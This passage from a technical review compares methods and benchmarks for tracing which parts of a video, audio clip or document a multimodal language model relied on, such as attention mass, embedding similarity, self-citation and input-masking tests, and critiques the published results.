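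ClinTrace can also flag sentences that the model made up. It gives each summary sentence a groundedness score, which is low if the sentence's tokens attended little to the source. The researchers had Claude label each sentence as fully, partly or not supported by the source, then tested how well low scores predicted unsupported sentences. On Qwen3-8B, one of the two models, embedding similarity predicted them better than the groundedness score did.

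That makes sense, because the question is whether the input supports the output. A model may attend heavily to a patient's symptoms while inventing a diagnosis to explain them. An invented diagnosis often adds new words, which lowers its cosine similarity to every sentence of the source. Embedding similarity should do worse when the fabrication changes a real sentence only slightly, such as by dropping a "not".

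In the printed examples, a low groundedness score could reflect a sentence's position rather than an invented claim. The four sentences summarizing one conversation scored 0.027, 0.023, 0.020 and 0.016. The last sentence linked the patient's symptoms to polycystic ovary syndrome, which nobody in the conversation had mentioned. In a second conversation, the scores also fell from sentence to sentence, and the invented claim again came last. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues note that attention to the source tends to decrease as a text gets longer. Always flagging the final sentence would have caught both invented claims, so a proper test has to compare sentences at the same position.

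Several radiology summaries began with the heading "IMPRESSION:", which Claude labelled as unsupported because it contains no finding. In two printed examples, the heading had a groundedness score of 0.034 or 0.035, close to or above that of the best-supported sentence. An automatic evaluation counts each of these headings as a missed hallucination, though the error would not matter to a doctor.

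### Long documents

*MultAttnAttrib* makes the closest comparison between using a model's attention to find the evidence for an answer and prompting the model to cite it, because both methods use Qwen3-VL-30B. Both also receive the document, question and answer. The prompted model replies with a quotation, the numbers of up to two images, or both. The test items form three groups, with evidence from a passage, an image or a combination.

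The paper also tests retrieval as a first step. In one set-up, an embedding model from Cohere picks the five passages and five images closest to the question and answer. In another, ColQwen, which embeds whole pages as pictures, picks five pages. Some prompted variants get captions in place of the images. The table gives F1 for the main combinations, with GPT-5.4 for comparison:

| Method | Passage | Image | Both |
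|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, prompted, full document | 0.485 | 0.617 | 0.493 |
| Qwen, prompted, Cohere and images | 0.531 | 0.560 | 0.554 |
| Qwen, prompted, Cohere and captions | 0.563 | 0.604 | 0.562 |
| Qwen, attention, full document | 0.596 | 0.776 | 0.582 |
| Qwen, attention, Cohere | 0.665 | 0.786 | 0.601 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted, full document | 0.596 | 0.732 | 0.511 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted, Cohere and captions | 0.888 | 0.759 | 0.663 |

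Attention beats prompting on the same model in every group. The paper reports a margin of over 20%, which is roughly right for the full document, where it ranges from 18% to 26%. Attention without retrieval leads the best prompted variant by only 6% on passages and 4% on combined evidence, but its lead on images remains large.

Part of the lead on passages comes from the length of the quotations. When a quotation is shorter than the labelled passage, the scoring multiplies recall by the quotation's length divided by the passage's length. For example, if the model quotes 43 words verbatim from a labelled passage of 100 words, precision is 1 and recall is 0.43. With Cohere's retrieval and the original images, prompted Qwen had a precision of 0.883 and a recall of 0.380. The high precision means that it usually quoted from the right passage. Its recall was low mainly because its quotations were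 only around 43% of the labelled length.

The attention method avoided this problem because it set its quotation length to the median length of the labelled passages in the 90 set-up items. With the same retrieval, its precision was 0.614 and its recall 0.726. For a reader who wants to find the right place in a document, the prompted model was arguably better than the attention method on passages, despite its lower F1. However, the prompt specified complete paragraphs, so Qwen also failed to follow its instructions. GPT-5.4 followed them better, with a recall of 0.720 in the same set-up.

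The number of sources matters in a similar way for images. Each image item has exactly one correct image. Prompted Qwen, given the full document, found it in 87.1% of cases, but its precision was 0.477, which suggests that it named nearly two sources per item. Attention found the image in 80.4% of cases, with a higher precision of 0.750. Its thresholds came from labelled items of the same kind, which also had one correct image each, while the prompt allowed Qwen to name up to two.

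The attention method had an advantage because its heads, thresholds and quotation length were all chosen using the 90 set-up items. The paper calls the method training-free, and the model's weights were indeed unchanged, but prompted Qwen got no examples. A few labelled examples in the prompt would have shown it how much to quote and how many sources to name. The 90 items were also sampled from the same small collection as the test questions, so they probably included questions about many of the test documents.

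A panel of three GPT-4o judges, whose scores did not depend on matching the label, gave more mixed results. On passages, attention scored lower than every prompted Qwen variant for relevance (0.691 against 0.712 to 0.741) but higher for support (0.741 against 0.623 to 0.651). The paper defines both measures as the share of citations that the judges found supportive, so it's unclear how they differ. On images, attention scored higher on both measures, but by a much smaller margin than on F1.

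How GPT-5.4 compares with attention depends on the prompting setup. Given the full document, GPT-5.4 tied with attention on passages and scored lower on images and combined evidence. With retrieval and captions, it scored 0.888 on passages, compared with 0.665 for attention using the same retrieval. It also scored higher on combined evidence, while attention stayed slightly ahead on images. The paper's claim that the method matches the latest frontier models is fair for images and full documents, but not for passages after retrieval.

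Retrieval by embeddings helped almost every method that searched for passages, which supports using embedding similarity as a first pass, followed by a more careful method. Cohere's retrieval raised attention's F1 on passages from 0.596 to 0.665, and it picked the top passages and the top images separately, so images were not ranked against text. Retrieving whole pages worked less well. With ColQwen, attention's recall on images fell from 0.804 to 0.662, presumably because the right page was often missing from the five it retrieved, and later steps cannot recover a missing page.

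These gains may be smaller elsewhere, such as in ordinary contracts or manuals, where many paragraphs look alike. The researchers built the single-source items from passages and images with dissimilar embeddings, and an embedding model finds a passage more easily when nothing else in the document resembles it.

### What the labels say about reliance

Of the two studies by Yan, OmniTrace asks Claude to label which inputs "directly support" a sentence, while ClinTrace asks it which chunks a sentence "is derived from". The ClinTrace wording sounds like a question about reliance, but Claude sees only the source and the finished sentence. It can tell that a chunk contains the information, but not whether Qwen used that chunk, another one with the same content or something from its training data. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational, not causal.

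In *MultAttnAttrib*, Qwen is prompted to find evidence for answers it did not write. Its scores therefore measure how well it finds evidence, not how well it identifies what it relied on for its own answers. Asking a model for the source of its own answer is a slightly different task, because the model may have a reason for the answer that is not in the document.

Reference labels differ most clearly from what the model relied on when the model is wrong. Suppose a model misreads the thermometer in the boiling-water clip and writes, "The water boils at 90 °C." It relied on seconds 4 to 6 and would have written something else without them. But those seconds show that the sentence is false, so the correct label under the OmniTrace prompt is an empty list. A method that found nothing would get full marks, while one that correctly traced the error to seconds 4 to 6 would lose points, even though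 it is the one someone would want for finding out why the model made the mistake.

Yan and colleagues report that models sometimes attended to the relevant evidence and still gave a wrong answer.

Support is the right thing to measure for a reader who wants to check a sentence, and asking a strong model is often a good way to find it. OmniTrace and ClinTrace both create their labels this way, relying on a large model's answer about which inputs support a sentence. Asking a 7B model the same question is the losing baseline. A reader who can send the source and the summary to a model such as GPT-5.4 may get better results by asking it for the evidence than by reading the attention of the small model that wrote the summary.

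## Benchmarks that check whether a model's stated citations support its claims

Reference labels can miss a valid source, so a method can lose points for a correct citation. Citation benchmarks can avoid this by having a person or a model judge whether the cited material entails the claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the material is accurate. These benchmarks test only self-attribution, so they don't measure whether attention or embedding similarity would have found better sources.

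### How MuRGAt scores an answer

*Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents MuRGAt, the most detailed test of this kind for video and sound. A model gets a multiple-choice question and a video with its soundtrack. It explains its reasoning and ends each factual sentence with citations that give a modality and a time, such as "(audio, 0:42-0:46)".

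Scoring takes three steps. A judge first drops sentences that nobody could check against the recording, such as "Therefore, option A is correct". A model then splits each remaining sentence that has citations into atomic facts, which are single claims that normally inherit all of the sentence's citations. Finally, a judge decides whether each fact's cited segments together entail it, and which of those segments it needs.

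Coverage is the share of checkable sentences with at least one citation. Recall is the share of facts that their citations fully support, and precision is the share of fact–citation pairs in which the citation helps to support the fact. The attribution score is the F1 of the two, and the total is

$$\text{MuRGAt score} = \text{coverage} \times \text{attribution}$$

Suppose a model describes the boiling-water clip in three sentences: "A pan stands on a stove. The water bubbles and the thermometer reads 100 °C (visual, 0:05; audio, 0:02). So the answer is B." The last sentence is excluded from scoring. One of the other two has a citation, so coverage is 0.5. The cited sentence contains two facts, and the picture at 0:05 supports both, so recall is 1. The sound at 0:02 supports neither, so only two of the four fact–citation pairs count and precision is 0.5. Attribution is 0.67 and the total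 score is 0.33.

*Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (Martin, Walden and colleagues, 2025) similarly scores citations claim by claim, but each citation refers to a whole video or document. A citation to a time span within a video is harder to get right and more useful to a reader.

Three Gemini models can do all of MuRGAt's scoring automatically. Wan and colleagues compared the automatic scores with human scores for 80 responses, which came from four models answering the same 20 questions. The correlation was 0.86, compared with 0.58 for the best of three simpler prompts. Much of that agreement probably comes from coverage, where the correlation was 0.97, because it is easy to see whether a sentence has a citation. The correlation was only 0.65 for precision and 0.59 for recall, so the score is better for ranking models than for deciding whether a particular citation is right.

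The automatic scorer may also overestimate support on difficult material. On Video-MMMU, which has lecture-style videos full of charts and formulas, people found full support for 24.8% of Gemini 3 Pro's facts. The scorer found full support for 71.3% on a larger set of questions from the same collection. On WorldSense, which has videos of everyday scenes, the two figures were close, at 61.6% and 66.6%. People scored only ten questions from each collection, and those from Video-MMMU may have been unusually hard. But the gap of more than 46 points is a reason to doubt the scorer's absolute scores on Video-MMMU.

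### Citing while writing and citing afterwards

The main experiment used 100 other questions from each collection and compared inline citation with an after-the-fact query. This query included the video again and the model's finished answer, with instructions to keep the wording unchanged, check any existing citations and add one to each factual claim that lacked one. The table gives MuRGAt scores out of 100. The last three models in the table accept images but have no audio encoder.

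| Model | WorldSense, inline | WorldSense, afterwards | Video-MMMU, inline | Video-MMMU, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.1 | 60.8 | 41.5 | 38.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.4 | 69.2 | 56.9 | 44.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 51.7 | 65.2 | 41.8 | 36.9 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 29.0 | 45.4 | 9.8 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 31.3 | 56.3 | 4.8 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-Instruct | 25.5 | 69.4 | 17.5 | 42.3 |
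| Qwen3-VL-Thinking | 30.8 | 48.2 | 7.6 | 18.9 |
| Molmo2 | 39.7 | 33.2 | 19.3 | 11.4 |

The second query helped nearly every model on WorldSense, where most questions are about recognizing what happens. For Gemini 3 Pro, coverage rose from 78.3% to 97.0%, while attribution barely changed, from 64.9 to 67.1. Almost all of the gain therefore came from citing sentences that had no citation before. In one example in the paper, an inline answer mentions a woman in blue overalls without a source, and the second pass adds a citation to the moment she appears. The second pass can find such details because they are visible in the video.

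Answers to Video-MMMU questions contain more steps that the model derived from background knowledge of the subject. No moment in the video shows these steps, but the second prompt still requires a citation for any that sound factual. Gemini 3 Pro's attribution score fell from 67.3 to 43.7, and its total score fell from 41.8 to 36.9. In Wan and colleagues' example about an electrical circuit, the inline version of the answer cites only the moment when an oscilloscope shows the current. The second version adds three citations, including one that attaches the words "the circuit" to an introductory frame.

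The Qwen models also gained on Video-MMMU, but for a less encouraging reason. Qwen3-Omni-Instruct's score nearly doubled because its coverage rose from 34.6% to 95.1%, even though its attribution fell from 21.8 to 17.9. A reader who checked its citations would have found full support for fewer than one fact in five. Multiplying by coverage treats a missing citation and a wrong one as equally bad. The wrong one is usually worse for a reader, because a missing citation at least shows that the claim needs checking.

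The same problem affects a comparison between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Both answered 86.0% of the Video-MMMU questions correctly with inline citations, but Pro scored 41.8 and Flash 56.9. Pro scored lower because it cited sources for only 63.4% of its checkable sentences, while Flash did so for 88.2%. The sources Pro gave were at least as good as Flash's, with attribution of 67.3 against 64.5. This breakdown doesn't support Wan and colleagues' conclusion that stronger models often answer from general knowledge and make up supporting citations.

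Requiring inline citations did not consistently make answers better or worse. Wan and colleagues describe a "reasoning tax" on WorldSense and a benefit on Video-MMMU, but the average change over all eight models was +0.3 points on WorldSense and −0.2 on Video-MMMU. Some individual changes were large, such as Qwen3-VL-Thinking's rise from 51% to 60% on Video-MMMU. With about 100 questions per collection, a change of one or two points for a single model means very little.

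### Citing sound without hearing it

Qwen3-VL and Molmo2 cannot process sound, but both cited audio. Wan and colleagues report that the highest share of citations to audio was 31.6% (185 of 586), for Qwen3-VL-Thinking with inline citation on Video-MMMU. However, their counts for Molmo2's second query give a higher share, 36.2% (1,406 of 3,881).

On WorldSense, the automatic judge accepted between 43% and 59% of these audio citations, depending on the model and method. A model given the video frames without the audio can write that a man moving his lips at a microphone is speaking, and cite the soundtrack for that second. The citation is correct because the soundtrack contains his voice, but the model cannot have relied on audio it never received.

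This is the clearest evidence against treating a citation as a record of what a model used. These models cannot process audio, so they could not have relied on it, yet their citations to it look normal and often pass an entailment check. The prompt contributed to this, since it told every model to listen to the audio and included sample citations to sound. The result therefore doesn't show how often a model that can process audio cites sound it did not use, but it does show that neither the form of a citation nor its correctness can establish whether the model used the cited input.

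Models with an audio encoder also cited audio less accurately than visual content. When Gemini 3 Pro used inline citation on Video-MMMU, the judge accepted 72.8% of its visual citations and 41.5% of its audio citations. The gap was smaller on WorldSense, where the judge accepted 66.4% of visual citations and 58.2% of audio citations.

### More reasoning and more structure

With more reasoning effort, Gemini 3 Pro gave citations for more of its sentences, but the citations themselves were hardly any better. When Wan and colleagues raised the effort from low to high, the model's score rose from 45.6 to 51.7 on WorldSense and from 32.4 to 41.8 on Video-MMMU, but attribution rose by only about one point on each.

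Gemini 3 Flash's score on WorldSense instead fell from 69.7 at minimal effort to 64.4 at high effort, and this time attribution fell too, from 70.5 to 66.5. On Video-MMMU, its score stayed between 55 and 57 at every setting. Wan and colleagues suggest that hidden reasoning in smaller models drifts away from verifiable evidence, but two models from one family are weak evidence for a claim about model size.

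Changing the procedure had a larger effect. In program-aided generation, the model first writes a plan made of small operations. One operation finds moments that match a description, another describes a single segment, and a third combines the descriptions into an answer without access to the video. After each operation, the system checks that the output follows from the evidence that went in. Wan and colleagues tried four versions with Gemini 3 Flash on WorldSense:

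| Method | MuRGAt score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Inline citation | 64.4 | 66.2% |
| After-the-fact query | 69.2 | 67.0% |
| Code-like plan, model states the times | 74.3 | 61.0% |
| Code-like plan, search tool finds the times | 76.4 | 60.0% |
| Plan in plain language, model states the times | 70.9 | 55.7% |
| Plan in plain language, search tool finds the times | 74.2 | 58.6% |

On average, the plans raised the score by 9.6 points over inline citation and lowered accuracy by 7.4 points. The gain over the after-the-fact query was about half as large. The plans also have an advantage because the built-in check tests for much the same thing as the scorer.

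These plans restrict which part of the video the model uses for each description, a benefit that the MuRGAt score does not measure. If the model receives only seconds 4 to 6 when it writes a description, that description cannot come from any other part of the video, though it could still come from general knowledge or from hints in the instruction that the plan passes along. Unlike an ordinary inline citation, this citation records the part of the video the model received. The same restriction probably causes the loss of accuracy, since the final step receives only a few descriptions and can't use anything the plan left out.

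### Images next to text

The closest counterpart for still images is *MAVIS*, a benchmark by Song, Park and Kim (2026). Its questions come from Reddit posts with a photograph, such as one of a machine part whose purpose the user wants to know. It has about 157,000 examples, and people checked the 1,000 in the test set. A system retrieves documents, which can be texts or images, and writes a long answer with inline citations. GPT-4.1 then rates whether the cited documents support each sentence fully (1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0). Its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.90 for recall and 0.80 for precision, well above the values for MuRGAt.

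The table gives the F1 of recall and precision when the system retrieved five documents from a collection of texts, of images, or of both:

| Model | Texts only | Images only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 66.7 | 17.0 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 77.9 | 49.2 | 72.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79.1 | 53.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4o | 73.4 | 37.1 | 62.1 |

All four models supported their sentences much less well with images than with text. This problem is harder to see in mixed collections, because the models then cite mostly text. On average, the precision of image citations fell from 46.9% with images alone to 26.8% in mixed collections, while the precision of text citations fell only from 75.2% to 71.9%. In a separate test, GPT-4o cited 58.2% of the images when given five images and no text, but only about 26% when a single text document was added.

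Song, Park and Kim attribute much of this to contextual bias, in which a model reads into an image what the question leads it to expect. They tested this by having the model write down the facts in each document separately, without seeing the question or the user's photograph, and then answer from these notes. The precision of image citations in mixed collections rose from 26.8% to 56.0%.

Contextual bias is a plausible explanation, but the experiment changed two things at once. The notes were written without the question in view, and they also turned every image into text, which these models handle better. Testing notes written with the question in view would have separated the two effects. The method is useful for improving citations whichever explanation is right.

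*MCiteBench* scores citations both by entailment and against reference labels, so the two can be compared. It has 3,000 questions about 1,749 research papers. For each question, the model gets five passages, figures or tables from the paper and must cite the ones it needs. In the harder group, the questions come from peer reviewers, and the correct sources are the ones the paper's authors pointed to in their reply. GPT-4o judges whether the cited items support what the model wrote.

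On the harder questions with one correct source, GPT-4o's own citations had an entailment F1 of 84.24. Against the authors' source, its F1 was 56.82, and it cited that source alone in only 24.50% of cases. Both results can be right, because other items from the same paper may also support the answer, and GPT-4o's answer may differ from the authors'. A high entailment score means that a reader can verify what the model wrote, even if the model didn't find the best evidence for the question.

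GPT-4o also judged its own output. Its judgments agreed well with people's, with an F1 of about 0.8 over more than 457 decisions. The paper also reports a check for self-preference with DeepSeek V3 as the judge, but this seems to concern answer quality, not citations, because GPT-4o's score in that check, 66.72, is identical to its answer accuracy on the whole benchmark.

Figures were harder than text in this benchmark as well. When GPT-4o only had to pick the most useful of five sources for a question, it was right 73% of the time when the source was a passage, 55% when it was a table and 52% when it was a figure. Some of its success with figures may come from their captions, since adding captions raised GPT-4o's entailment F1 over the whole benchmark from 76.54 to 87.43. But captions lowered the smaller GPT-4o mini's F1 from 55.51 to 49.53.

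### Whole documents and newer models

Choosing among five items is easier than finding evidence in a long file, as *MultAttnAttrib* objects to both MCiteBench and MAVIS. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CiteVQA*, gave 20 models whole PDFs, averaging about 41 pages, and asked them to answer questions and draw a box around each piece of evidence. An answer passes their strict test if it is correct and its citations either support it, in the opinion of a judge model, or match enough of the reference boxes. Some of the results, with the average mark for the answers in the middle column, are:

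| Model | Answer score, out of 100 | Passed the strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.1 | 76.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 84.5 | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5% |

Four of these models answer almost equally well but differ greatly in citation quality, so a good answer is weak evidence of good citations. Imprecisely drawn boxes explain little of this difference. Boxes in the right place but with the wrong edges made up 1–5% of failures, while citations to the wrong page or element made up 35–52%. Wrong answers accounted for the rest.

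Image resolution matters more. When Ma and colleagues halved the number of pixels per page for Qwen3-VL-235B, its answer score fell from 72.3 to 66.8, but its pass rate fell from 22.5% to 11.8%. The open models received smaller page images than GPT-5.4, and the Gemini models read the PDFs directly, so the table exaggerates the difference in ability between open and closed models.

Overlap with a reference box doesn't show that the cited region supports the answer. *MCite-RL* (2026), a paper on training models to cite regions of documents, therefore adds a judge that is given only the cited region, the question and the answer. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's citations passed in 28.15% and 26.79% of cases on two datasets but only 2.20% on a third, where the older GPT-4o reached 17.00%. Such a low rate may reflect how a model writes coordinates more than whether it found the evidence.

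The newest results for video with sound come from *EvaOmni* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, November 2026), which tested 24 models on 1,027 questions. Each model had to return an answer with the time spans of its audio and visual evidence. The scoring compares these spans with ones that people marked, so it measures agreement with labels, not whether the evidence entails the answer. Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, answering 79.4% of the questions correctly. It scored 70.8% for overlapping the marked evidence, with wrong answers counted as zero, so among its correct answers it overlapped about 89% of the marked spans. This measure is lenient because any overlap counts, and citing the whole video would overlap every marked span.

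The stricter measure is the lower of the IoU for sound and the IoU for pictures. On this measure, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 35.1%, or about 0.44 per correct answer. On the questions that need the most reasoning, it scored 12.3%, although its accuracy was still 79.1%. Current models can thus often point a reader to roughly the right part of a video, but not to the exact seconds, especially when the evidence is spread over several moments.

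People scored 94.3% on the same measure, but that is not a general human standard. *EG-VQA* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) required each piece of video evidence to match a reference in both its time span and its description. People reached an F1 of 56.34, and the best commercial model tested, GPT-5.6 Luna, reached 10.56. People can reasonably differ on where an event begins and how to describe it, so even a careful person who has found the right evidence can fail to match the reference.

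## Tests that hide parts of the input

The revised version of OmniTrace tests reliance, which neither reference labels nor entailment checks measure, by hiding parts of recordings, videos and illustrated documents. It applies the same test to embedding similarity, self-attribution and attention mass.

### From a hidden second to a lift

The test starts with a response that the model has already written. Yan and colleagues feed this text back to the model, a procedure called teacher forcing, once with the full input and once with a set of source units $H$ hidden. As in leave-one-out, they record the loss of log-probability, here averaged over the $T$ tokens of the response:

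$$\Delta(H) = \frac{1}{T} \bigl( \log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y \mid x \setminus H) \bigr)$$

With natural logarithms, this drop is in nats per token. A drop of 0.1 means tokens are about 10% less probable on average.

The test replaces the hidden part of the input with a placeholder of the same size, rather than cutting it out, so that every other unit keeps its position and timestamp. A second of video becomes black frames, a second of sound becomes silence, an image becomes a black image, and a passage becomes blank tokens. The replacement happens before the encoder, so the hidden content cannot spread into neighbouring tokens.

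Hiding almost anything makes the text somewhat less probable. The researchers therefore also hide the same number of random units, in three separate draws, and subtract the average drop. What remains is the lift:

$$\text{lift} = \Delta(\text{top units}) - \text{mean } \Delta(\text{random units})$$

Suppose a model has described the boiling-water clip in two sentences of equal length, "A pan stands on a stove" and "The water boils at 100 °C." A method ranks seconds 4 and 5 highest. These are invented drops in nats per token:

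| Hidden | Pan sentence | Boiling sentence | Whole response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds 4 and 5 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Two random seconds | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The lift is 0.12 − 0.03 = 0.09. Sentence lift makes the same comparison for one sentence, using the units that rank highest for that sentence. For the boiling sentence, it is 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15. Sentence specificity compares the sentence with the rest of the response while the same units are hidden, which gives 0.20 − 0.04 = 0.16. If a clip has only one sharp frame, every sentence may depend on it, and each would then have a high lift for that frame but a specificity near zero.

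Keeping the output text fixed and measuring its probability avoids much of the noise that comes from generating a new answer on each run. In *Counterfactual Sensitivity Is Not Repairability*, AlHamidi, Khanbayov and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that retrieves video frames, has a model describe them in text and answers from the descriptions. The agent generated a new answer on each run, and its answer changed in 63.9% of reruns with the retrieved frames scrambled, but also in 34.6% of reruns with the frames intact. A drawback of fixed text is that a small drop in probability may never change what the model writes.

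### Results on Qwen2.5-Omni

Yan and colleagues took 300 video questions from NExT-GQA and 249 audio questions from MMAU. Both sets are multiple-choice, and the model has to explain its reasoning before giving a letter. The videos last 10 to 90 seconds and have no soundtrack. The audio clips last up to 35 seconds, and the audio set includes only questions whose answer depends on part of the clip. After they set some questions aside to check a threshold, 246 video and 196 audio questions remained. For documents, they used 400 questions from MMDocRAG, each with about ten passages and five images from a long document.

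The table gives the lift on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B when each method's top units make up 20% of the duration, or 2 of the 15 document excerpts. Self-attribution is an exception, since its test hides whatever the model cited. The last column gives sentence specificity on documents.

| Method | Video | Audio | Documents | Specificity, documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0.008 | 0.034 | 0.216 | 0.156 |
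| Self-attribution | 0.013 | 0.040 | 0.184 | 0.317 |
| Attention mass | 0.016 | 0.077 | 0.351 | 0.245 |
| Attention mass, trained heads | 0.014 | 0.081 | 0.374 | 0.250 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.016 | 0.100 | 0.368 | 0.286 |
| ContextCite | 0.016 | 0.099 | 0.389 | 0.285 |

Every method does better than chance. On audio, hiding the units with the most attention mass makes the text about 7% less probable per token than hiding random units does, compared with about 3% for embedding similarity. The difference between the two methods is 0.044 nats (95% interval 0.031 to 0.057), so the random draws don't explain it. On documents the gap is smaller, and the effect for attention mass is 1.6 times the effect for embedding similarity.

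Embedding similarity is weakest at telling a response's sentences apart when the input is audio. Its specificity is 0.005, compared with 0.084 for attention mass. The seconds of audio it picks matter barely more to the sentence being explained than to the rest of the response. This is consistent with a score based on shared topics, since sentences about a short clip tend to have the same topic.

Yan and colleagues report that attention mass recovers 77–96% of leave-one-out's effect at the budgets in the table. But when each method may hide only 10% of the duration, attention mass achieves half of leave-one-out's lift on video and two thirds on audio. At 50%, its lift on video exceeds leave-one-out's, 0.027 to 0.020. The 10% result is the better guide for a reader who wants one or two seconds to replay.

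The self-attribution row is not directly comparable with the others because it comes from a separate run with inline citation and covers only the responses that contain a valid citation, which are a minority for audio and video. For a matched comparison, Yan and colleagues took the responses that cite something, counted the cited units, and hid the same number of units with the most attention mass. The attention units had 3.1 times the lift of the cited ones on audio and 1.7 times on documents, and the two were level on video.

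The gap is wider on audio than on documents, probably because Qwen2.5-Omni is bad at writing timestamps. Some of its audio citations repeat the example in the instructions. The audio result is therefore evidence against relying on the spans this model writes, but much weaker evidence against the idea that a model could report its sources.

Self-attribution also has the highest sentence specificity on documents, higher even than leave-one-out. When the model cites a passage for a sentence, that passage tends to matter to that sentence and not to the others. Part of this could be an artefact if the fixed text includes the citation itself, because hiding passage 3 would then also make the marker for passage 3 less probable.

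### The order changes on MiniCPM-o

Yan and colleagues then ran every method on MiniCPM-o 4.5, with the attention settings they had fixed on Qwen2.5-Omni:

| Method | Video | Audio | Documents | Specificity, documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0.030 | 0.067 | 0.248 | 0.282 |
| Self-attribution | 0.026 | 0.064 | 0.267 | 0.903 |
| Attention mass | 0.024 | 0.136 | 0.105 | 0.098 |
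| Attention mass, trained heads | 0.067 | 0.169 | 0.432 | 0.507 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.037 | 0.189 | 0.451 | 0.545 |
| ContextCite | 0.050 | 0.193 | 0.453 | 0.542 |

On documents, self-attribution and embedding similarity both beat default attention mass by a factor of more than two, so switching to attention for this model based only on the Qwen2.5-Omni results would have produced worse sources. Default attention mass still passes the paper's basic test, because the units it picks matter more than random ones, but so does embedding similarity. The lift was positive for 64% of the document questions, compared with 95% on Qwen2.5-Omni.

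Self-attribution does especially well at the sentence level, with a specificity of 0.903. That figure covers only the 227 responses that cite a source, while the other rows cover all 400 questions, and the possible artefact with citation markers applies here too. However, in the matched comparison on responses that cite a source, the cited excerpts and video seconds both mattered more than the same number of units chosen by attention. Attention did better only on audio, with a lift of 0.098 against 0.064 for self-attribution.

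The cause seems to be the location of the useful attention in the network. The default method averages all heads in the last third of the layers. When the researchers instead trained a weight for every head, only 18–21% of the total weight for MiniCPM-o fell on those late layers, compared with about a third for Qwen2.5-Omni. On document questions not used in training, the trained scores had a correlation of 0.94 with the measured effects of hiding, compared with 0.52 for the default. So the model's attention does contain the information, but the default method uses the wrong layers. Training the weights takes 32 extra runs per training question, so the method loses its main advantage, which is that it needs no preparation.

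For Qwen3-Omni-30B, default attention mass has a lift of 0.033 on video, 0.112 on audio and 0.316 on documents. The method therefore transfers to a third model, but it can't be ranked there against embedding similarity, leave-one-out or ContextCite, which have no results on that model. The lifts on video and audio are higher than on Qwen2.5-Omni, but this doesn't show that attention works better on Qwen3-Omni, because every method will have a higher lift on a model that depends more on its input.

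The paper compares Qwen3-Omni's citations with attention on audio, where the cited seconds had a lift of 0.127 and the attention units 0.152. Attention's lift was therefore 1.2 times that of the citations, compared with 1.5 times for MiniCPM-o and 3.1 times for Qwen2.5-Omni. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but the 3.1 clearly reflects one model's weak citations rather than self-attribution in general.

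The same test shows that voting is fragile. Yan and colleagues built a variant that uses filtered votes from single tokens and is close to the first version of OmniTrace. On Qwen2.5-Omni, the model they developed it for, the variant matched attention mass on audio and documents. On MiniCPM-o, its audio lift was 0.020, compared with 0.143 for attention mass in the same run. Reading only the last layer, another option in the first version, removed more than half of the lift on Qwen3-Omni in every modality.

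### Which methods the design favours

Leave-one-out and ContextCite have a built-in advantage in the test, because both hide units with the same placeholders and score them by the same loss of probability that the test measures. Yan and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the two methods as a practical upper bound. The bound is not strict, since trained heads beat both methods on MiniCPM-o's videos. This is probably because 32 random runs give a noisy estimate for about 40 units with tiny effects, whereas the training pools runs from many questions.

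EAGLE has the same advantage, but more directly. It searches for patches that are sufficient and necessary for the text, and Chen and colleagues evaluate it with two scores that measure much the same thing. Insertion is the average probability of the text as the top patches are returned to the image, and deletion is the average probability as they are removed. As expected, EAGLE did better than two gradient-based methods on captions from Qwen2.5-VL 7B. Its insertion score was 0.70, while both of the others had 0.56, and its deletion score, where lower is better, was 0.46, compared with their 0.51 and 0.55. The experiment did not include self-attribution or embedding similarity, so it does not show how those would rank.

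Attention mass also had some advantage, because it was tuned using the causal test, while embedding similarity and self-attribution were not. The trained heads learned from runs with the same placeholders as the test, though on different questions. Even for the default version, the researchers chose the last third of the layers by comparing several settings with the causal test on 200 separate video questions. They did this on Qwen2.5-Omni, so the results on that model are the most favorable to attention.

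The choice of filler can decide the outcome. Yan and colleagues tried replacing every token of a passage with the same average vector instead of a blank token. Hiding a single random passage this way lowered the text's log-probability by 1.70 nats per token, whichever passage it was, leaving less than a fifth of its probability per token. With blank tokens the drop was 0.03 nats. A passage of identical average vectors is unlike anything in the model's training data, so the larger drop reflects the effect of unfamiliar input rather than the loss of the passage's content. For sound and video the two fillers gave similar lifts, for example 0.069 and 0.078 on Qwen2.5-Omni's audio.

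Tests that hide input by replacing it with silence or black frames can miss evidence that is itself silent or dark. Suppose a model is given audio of a fan stopping and writes, "The fan falls silent." Replacing the quiet second after the hum with silence barely changes the input, so the drop is close to zero even if the model relied on that second completely. The same problem arises with the sentence "No alarm goes off during the experiment" and with a video in which the lights go out.

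The reverse test hides everything except a method's top units and measures how much more likely the text remains than when random units are kept. It agrees with the main test on audio and documents but is less reliable on video, partly because the model then sees mostly black frames. At the 10% budget, a single question dominates the comparison between attention and embedding similarity, because keeping only the units chosen by embedding similarity lowered the text's log-probability by 11 nats per token on that question.

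### Small effects and repeated evidence

Hiding parts of a video barely changes the log-probability of Qwen2.5-Omni's text. Hiding the 20% with the most attention mass lowers it by 0.020 per token, hiding a random 20% lowers it by 0.004, and hiding a random half lowers it by 0.016.

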